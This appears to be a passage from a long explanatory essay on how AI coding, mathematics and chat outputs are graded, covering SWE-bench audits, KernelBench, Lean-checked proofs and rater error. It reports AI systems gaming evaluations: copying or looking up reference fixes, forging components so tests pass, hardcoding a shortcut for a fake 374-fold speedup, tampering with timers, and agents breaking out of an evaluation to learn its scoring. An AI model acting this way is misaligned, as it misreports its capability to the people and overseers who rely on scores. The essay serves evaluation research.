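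*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model more reliable at each step can itself make new problems solvable. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will succeed about once in 120 billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. It can now solve a problem that it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

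Both sides compare an RL-tuned model with its base model, rather than comparing its programs with those in the training data. Suppose a base model solves a new problem once in 200 attempts, and RL raises this to nine in ten. With 1,024 attempts, both models will almost certainly solve it, so pass@1,024 shows no gain. But a user who asks once will now usually get a working program for a problem that nobody had solved in the training data. Conversely, a problem that only the RL-tuned model solves may be easy for a good programmer. To test whether a model writes better programs than people do, evaluators have to give the model and people the same new problems, as at the IOI.

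## Software repairs checked by test suites and by maintainers

Tests can also check a change to a large existing program, but they usually come with the change a programmer originally made. SWE-bench, released in 2023, grades models with such tests. Its problems are bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For each problem, a programmer had already written a solution, and the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, had accepted it.

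### How SWE-bench scores a repair

The model gets the text of the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and it edits the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that a program then runs on the edited code. One set fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The other passes both before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else. The model isn't shown either set, and its code has to pass every test in both.

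The model's code doesn't have to resemble the human fix, but the tests can depend on that fix's details. In one problem from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The human fix phased the setting out, so the test requires a warning with the exact wording the programmers chose in a discussion that isn't given to the model. A model that makes the setting work fails the test.

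OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove problems with vague descriptions or tests likely to reject valid solutions. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 for both faults. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 for either fault, or reported another major one. This eliminated 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to the new set being easier.

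### The February 2026 audit

In the six months before February 2026, the top score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tests were limiting scores. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

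They found material defects in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests were too strict about how the model wrote its solution. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous defects.

Tests can be too strict, as in a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer added but the task description never mentions. If a model's solution has no function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking whether the diagrams are right.

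A problem from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that cover too much. The human fix dealt with three separate reports, and the tests check all three, but the model is given only one. Models often fixed the fault in that report and failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 defective problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. More problems could be defective, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Tests that are too lax would most likely be among those.

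### How memory helps with an unfair test

Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible to pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had put in this category. For one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned the name from Django's release notes or similar text in its training data.

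This kind of contamination matters even for a model that can write the repair unaided. A model that remembers the human fix can pass by using the same name, while a good programmer who has never seen that fix will probably choose a different name and fail.

Memorization can also hide large differences between models. Suppose two models each solve 404 of the 500 problems (80.8%), but one solves none of the 82 defective problems and the other solves 31. The first has then solved 97% of the remaining 418 problems, and the second only 89%.

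To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks. But OpenAI published selected examples and no overall rate, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised each model's score.

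### Why SWE-Bench Pro did not solve the problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Many tasks require changes to several files. A professional engineer reviewed every task and removed ambiguous tests. When *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on Verified.

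The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common finding was that the tests were too lax. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time. Another task's tests required a wrong answer because they had copied a bug in the project that made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of".

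The recommendation lasted five months, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

For this audit, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. In one broken task, the description showed a line of text starting with one space, but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra also notes, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

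A model can score 80% even though only about 70% of the tasks are sound, because "broken" means that the grade is unreliable, and some broken tasks are easy to pass. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. The agents' count leaves 531 sound tasks and the engineers' count leaves 482, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers' count.

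Lax tests can explain part of this. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it also passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults, such as unstated requirements, depending on whose judgments are used. It could have passed these by guessing what the tests required, reproducing a memorized human fix or looking the fix up.

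Many models looked up fixes. The problems came from public projects, so a model with internet access could find the accepted solution, and some copies of the project included it in their stored history. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Blocking these routes lowered its score from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could therefore solve most of the tasks for which it had retrieved fixes without looking them up, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

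Copying can also look like a benefit of RL. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe an RL training run at the AI company Poolside in which the model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had learned to find reference solutions in the stored history. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly.

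### What maintainers thought of passing patches

A project's maintainers may still reject a repair that passes every test. In a March 2026 study, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI models for 95 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by the original human programmers and were not told which patches came from people.

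The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points without it.

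These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all the models' patches, or 34% after the adjustment. The adjustment is imprecise because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, a substantial difference even at the low end.

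Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

- The patch did not solve the problem or contained bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for instance because it was too wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's rejected patches failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, though about as many of its patches passed the tests.

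METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt at a patch, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The study covers only three projects and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so its 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

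Maintainer review can also show that a model is better than the original programmer, which the tests can't do. Every human fix passes SWE-bench's tests by design, so the human score is always 100%. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes, so a model could have had a lower rejection rate, though none in the study came close.

### Tests that are both too strict and too lax

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about false negatives, which are correct patches that fail the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. But OpenAI found that most of the problems it audited had tests that could reject correct solutions.

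Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI and METR chose what to review. OpenAI reviewed only problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are more common among those. METR reviewed failed patches from several models, including weak ones that often failed because their code was wrong. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

A simple calculation shows how much the strength of the model matters. Assume that 82 of the 500 problems have tests that reject every solution, and that a model writes correct patches equally often for those problems and the other 418:

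| Share of patches that are correct | Score on all 500 problems | Share of failed patches that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 33% | 10% |
| 69% | 58% | 27% |
| 97% | 81% | 84% |

With the same tests, faulty repairs cause most of the weakest model's failures but fewer than half of the strongest model's. The middle row matches the average test score in METR's study, but 27% is well above METR's one in 27, or 4%.

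The remaining difference arises partly because OpenAI asked whether a patch could work, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept it. Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. If they accepted the same share of correct patches that failed the tests, they would accept about 11% of all the failed patches in the middle row. The observed rate of one in 27 comes from too small a sample to rule out 11%, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%.

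The same set of tests can therefore reject good repairs and accept bad ones. It might require a particular function name without checking an important part of what the function does. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found both kinds of fault when they repaired the benchmark. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the description did not state. In 34, the tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, and the tests would accept a version that never stored or returned anything.

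Overly strict tests can reject correct repairs, and lax tests can accept wrong ones. Because these errors push the average score in opposite directions, the average can look reasonable even when many individual grades are wrong. Strict tests also favor models that have memorized the human fix, while lax tests favor models that stop as soon as the code appears to work.

### The repaired benchmark

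Dan and colleagues released their revision in October 2026. They corrected 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. When they revised a description that the audits had flagged, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a repair from the new text alone. They kept the new description only if this repair passed the hidden tests. They also blocked internet access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project, because some models had forged missing software components that made the tests pass.

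Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%). Clearer descriptions account for some of the improvement. Of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, 18 had previously not been solved by any system the team tried, and all the leading systems now solve 15. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the tasks and their fixes were public before the models were trained, so the models may have memorized some fixes, and blocking internet access doesn't remove what they memorized.

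At 99.4%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper models and for detecting new faults in a coding tool, which would show up as failures on tasks that every recent system solves.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

SWE-bench's tests leave out maintainability more completely than any other quality. Maintainability is how easily other programmers can understand and change the code later. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, set out to measure it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped them create tasks and define the requirements a solution must meet before a maintainer would accept it.

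One task is to create a function that prints warnings and to use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. This works because both methods currently send text to the same place, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The patch would pass a test of the program's current behavior, but FrontierCode rejects it.

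FrontierCode combines several kinds of grader. Ordinary tests check that the code works and that nothing else has broken. Other programs check that the patch changes no more than it needs to, and that any tests the model wrote fail on the original code, as they should if they detect the problem. A model grades style and design against a rubric. If a solution uses different names from the reference, another model can adapt the tests, which would avoid the failure in the pylint example. A patch that fails any essential requirement gets zero.

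Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) has larger tasks and stricter requirements, some of which concern thoroughness. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the description mentions only one, the model should also find and fix the other. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%.

Models with similar test-suite scores can score very differently on FrontierCode 2.0. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, but they scored 17.7% and 42.8%, respectively, on FrontierCode 2.0. Maintainability can't explain the whole difference, because FrontierCode's tasks are also harder and their descriptions leave more for the model to work out.

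FrontierCode 2.0 does not treat the accepted human fix as the best possible answer. Reviews often found cases that the fix had overlooked, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the accepted change. In one project, an AI agent used for checking found a security vulnerability in the accepted code.

By late 2026, SWE-bench had no single successor. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has changed the benchmarks in its coding index several times. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions. The company switched to DeepSWE, which the research organization Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks written from scratch, with hand-written tests of what the code does. FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October.

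According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the November version of the index gives equal weight to a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, a set of questions about existing code, and FrontierCode 2.0. On FrontierCode, a patch gets zero if the model looked up the original solution.

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, which makes contamination less likely but prevents other researchers from auditing them as they audited SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark independently, but with the same tasks and rubrics, so its results would reflect any mistakes in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version of FrontierCode "Not enough info", and its *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed".

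## New algorithms and proofs that no reference contains

Many of SWE-bench's faults arose because its tests came from a human programmer's fix. In some areas of mathematics and computing, a grader can instead work directly from the definition of the problem. It can check exactly whether an output is valid, and often how good it is, so an output can score higher than the best solution people have found.

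### Checking a multiplication scheme by algebra

Matrix multiplication combines two grids of numbers, A and B, into a third, C. For 2×2 grids, the textbook method computes each entry of C from two products. The top right entry, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The four entries take eight multiplications in all. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. Two of its products are

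m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Their sum is

m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂,

which is c₁₂. A program can expand the brackets for the other three entries in the same way. If all four match the textbook formulas, the method is correct for every pair of matrices, whereas unit tests cover only the inputs someone chose.

The same check works for larger matrices. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) explains that a scheme with R multiplications is equivalent to writing a fixed array of numbers, the matrix multiplication tensor, as a sum of R simple terms. A program can verify the scheme by adding up the terms and comparing the total with the tensor.

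Fewer multiplications are better because the entries can themselves be matrices. A program can split a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to them, and repeat the process within each block. Each doubling in size then requires 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, that means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. This saving doesn't depend on who found the scheme. The method needs extra additions, so it may not save time on small matrices.

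Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022, Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a system trained by RL to search for multiplication schemes by playing a one-player game. Each move adds a term, which corresponds to one multiplication, and subtracts a point from the score. A game succeeds when the terms add up to the tensor that represents matrix multiplication, so every successful game produces a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor found a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

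AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses complex numbers and 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic then removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2%, but applying the scheme recursively compounds the saving to about 12% for 4,096×4,096 matrices. Nobody knows whether 48 is the minimum. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports a best proven lower bound of 34.

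In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system includes good earlier attempts in later prompts. The model's parameters stay fixed during this search, so it involves no RL tuning. A system can therefore beat the best human result without RL on the problem, as long as it has an exact grader and can make many attempts.

### RL on a single open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) asked whether it helps to keep training a model while it works on a problem. Paul Erdős posed one of their test problems in 1955. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that, when every member of the second set is subtracted from every member of the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference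 −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different values. For large n, the smallest possible count is about cn, where c is a constant whose exact value is unknown.

A list of numbers can prove an upper bound on c. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives the formula. Take N numbers hᵢ between 0 and 1 with an average of 1/2, where each hᵢ is the share of one stretch of the number line that goes into the first set. Then c is at most

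(2/N) × the maximum over all shifts s of Σ hᵢ(1 − hᵢ₊ₛ).

If every hᵢ is 1/2, the largest sum is N/4, which occurs at a shift of zero and proves that c is at most 0.5. A better list proves a smaller upper bound, which a program can confirm by arithmetic alone.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, starts from the open model gpt-oss-120b. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 programs that build or improve a solution, and RL then adjusts the model using their scores. New attempts usually start from promising earlier solutions. A run costs about $500.

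Ordinary RL raises the average reward, but only the best output matters in a search for a new record. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes ln E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's outputs, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose one strategy always earns 1, while another earns 2 on 5% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.1. But with β at 10, the second scores higher on the objective, 17 against 10.

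The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human results, AlphaEvolve's best results, and 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. The two autocorrelation inequalities concern how a function overlaps with a mirrored copy of itself.

| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
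| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover beat the untrained model on all four problems with the same number of attempts. But the untrained model started from scratch each time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of reusing earlier solutions. On the Erdős problem, repeated attempts alone beat AlphaEvolve by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin.

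The researchers report every problem they tried, including those where they set no record. TTT-Discover did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second inequality, only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and did not beat the top human entry in a second GPU contest.

The Erdős record has since fallen again. *EvoDuet* (2026) reports a bound of 0.380871 from EinsteinArena, a project in which AI agents work on open problems. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that c lay between 0.379005 and 0.380927. The new bound is a small but real advance that narrows that range by about 3%.

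Rewarding the best attempts so strongly can also make the model abandon a promising approach too early. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for exploration. A small network learns to predict how each word the model writes will change the model's internal state, and the model earns extra reward for some unusual word choices whose effects the network predicted badly. Averaged over three runs, this method beat TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best reported result on the sixth. The programs also became more varied, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the improvement.

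### When the score is speed

Code speed isn't limited to what humans have achieved either, but a program can't verify speed by algebra. The program has to run the code and time it, which leaves more room for reward hacking. GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems, are a well-studied example.

KernelBench has 250 problems in which a model must write a faster replacement for code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Its harness, the software that runs and scores submissions, compares the new code's output with PyTorch's on random inputs and then times both. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked the results of seven leading models. One KernelBench problem was to speed up the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the right output always matched the input. GPT-5.5 wrote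 code that recognized the test input's dimensions and returned the input unchanged. The harness accepted this and recorded a 374-fold speedup.

KernelBench averages speedups using the geometric mean. Among 100 problems, one false 374x speedup raises that average by about 6%, so a few of them can make an average slowdown look like a speedup.

Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller or negative inputs. They also turned on a standard setting in the PyTorch baseline that uses the chip's faster circuits with slightly lower precision. GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its code was slower on average. The fairer baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for the hidden tests alone. Much of the apparent gain came from the slow original baseline rather than from reward hacking.

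Some of the gains were real. GPT-5.5's code still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. In a separate test with a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5's code averaged a 1.63x speedup over PyTorch on problems that combine several operations.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. The most common method was to compute with less precision than the task required. Other submissions interfered with the timer, did work where the timer didn't record it, or stored correct results during the accuracy check and reused them during the speed test.

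Whether lower precision counts as cheating depends on the rules. TTT-Discover's winning GPU program also used it, and the contest's organizers accepted this because the output stayed within the stated tolerance. But they warned that the lower precision could cause numerical problems in a full application.

Researchers have fixed test harnesses in several ways. In the original KernelBench, code that computed only part of its output could pass because it reused memory that still held the reference program's results. *Kevin* (2025) fixed this by running the new code before the reference program. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests the code inside a complete AI system and prevents it from accessing the programs that measure time and accuracy. *CANN Bench* (2026) credits speed only if it can attribute the measured work to the submitted code.

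These repairs address known exploits, but a model can find new ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could anticipate their four fixed types of input, and could use feedback about failed tests to adapt to the tests instead of correcting its code. In August 2026, METR found that AI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

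### Answer keys and expert marking in mathematics

In mathematics, grading with an answer key checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions you can create inside a circle by joining five points on it with straight lines. For one to four points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A model that guesses the number keeps doubling will correctly answer 16. The doubling rule is wrong, since six points create at most 31 regions, but you can't detect the error by checking only the answer for five points.

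In the spring of 2025, researchers found that models were much better at finding correct answers to competition problems than at writing proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark models' written solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models produced these solutions soon after the contest, so contamination was unlikely. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks and every other model earned less than 5%, although leading models did very well in contests that check only a final number. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi and colleagues also found that correct answers to olympiad problems often came from spotting patterns or taking shortcuts rather than from valid reasoning.

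In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. The low marks that models received in the spring therefore did not show a lasting inability to write proofs.

Experts can recognize a valid proof that nobody anticipated, but marking takes time. Model judges are faster but make mistakes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a model check each proof eight times and accepts the proof only if it passes every check. If each check independently had a 40% chance of catching a flaw, the eight together would catch it 98% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejected 3% of correct proofs, the eight together would reject 22% of them. In practice, the checks are not independent,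 because the model can miss the same flaw every time.

Long research proofs are hard for people too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page proof, written without AI, that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted as a draft in November 2026. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

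### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by the rules of logic. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

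People used to do nearly all the work of translating proofs into such a language. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, consisting of 13 million lines of Lean that AI had generated in 11 days.

Lean can also supply a reward for RL, since it checks proofs without a person or a reference proof. Google DeepMind used it this way to train AlphaProof, one of two systems that together reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

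A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone writes "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the statement becomes false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement, so a model rewarded for proving or disproving it could earn the reward with a one-line disproof.

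Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. Lean code can also leave out a paper's main theorem, as it did for around 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had not claimed that the code for those 38 stated the main theorem.

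A Lean proof does not necessarily verify the written proof that comes with it. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow did not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is proved, but the written argument could still be wrong.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, as did an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. The "disproof" exploited a different bug in each, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's developers released a fix for Lean's bug an hour after receiving a report of it.

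They then made it easier to check a proof with several kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so the developers also had AI translate the kernel into another programming language, and a false proof would have to get past both versions.

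### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and no written paper accompanied it.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. For a complex number s with a real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

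Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis: if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The details matter, as they did for Fermat's theorem. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the formula uses n + 1 to make the exceptions start at −2. It excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, including ζ at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

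The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people ran the code through Lean without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement, so the code could not have succeeded by changing a definition. Finally, several kernels, including con-leche, checked a plain exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

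Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The code proves five theorems, covering the original hypothesis and a generalization to related functions. The check confirmed that the proofs rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes this check in its guidelines because a proof could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

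On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements. Rubinstein's checks finished the next day, and all six kernels accepted the new version.

The shorter proof is about 1/220 the length of the first. Lean can verify that both prove the theorem, but it can't be used to judge which is clearer or more useful. Their lengths are easy to compare, but length is only a rough guide to how well a proof explains its result.

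The checks establish whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intend by the Riemann hypothesis. The risk of a mistake there is very small, because the statement is short and experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. The checks also don't measure how much of the work the model did. Torres describes Alpöge guiding Claude for months, so the proof is evidence of what they achieved together and doesn't isolate the effect of RL tuning.

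Understanding the proof will take longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them. The first had a readable paper, the second had a paper that still needed substantial rewriting, and the Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated November 22, has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements. The Lean code contains a complete proof, but the guide does not yet include a readable proof of any of the 13.

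## Chat answers judged by raters and users

Lean can check a proof because someone has stated the theorem exactly. Most requests to a chatbot don't specify exactly what a good answer is, so developers rely on people's judgments, both to compare models and to build the reward for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained and monitored the labelers in its summarization experiment. People who judge chat answers often have less training and less time, and many are users voting on answers to questions they have just asked.

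### Three minutes to check a long story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could spot a model's mistakes before and after RL tuning. It gives the clearest evidence of rater error, although researchers now dispute how far the results apply to ordinary training. The models had 7 billion parameters and are long out of date.

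One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters saw all of this and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs. People working without time limits wrote the answer keys and the benchmark's unit tests.

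The 35 raters for the passages were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Raters earned more money for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an output came from the tuned or the untuned model.

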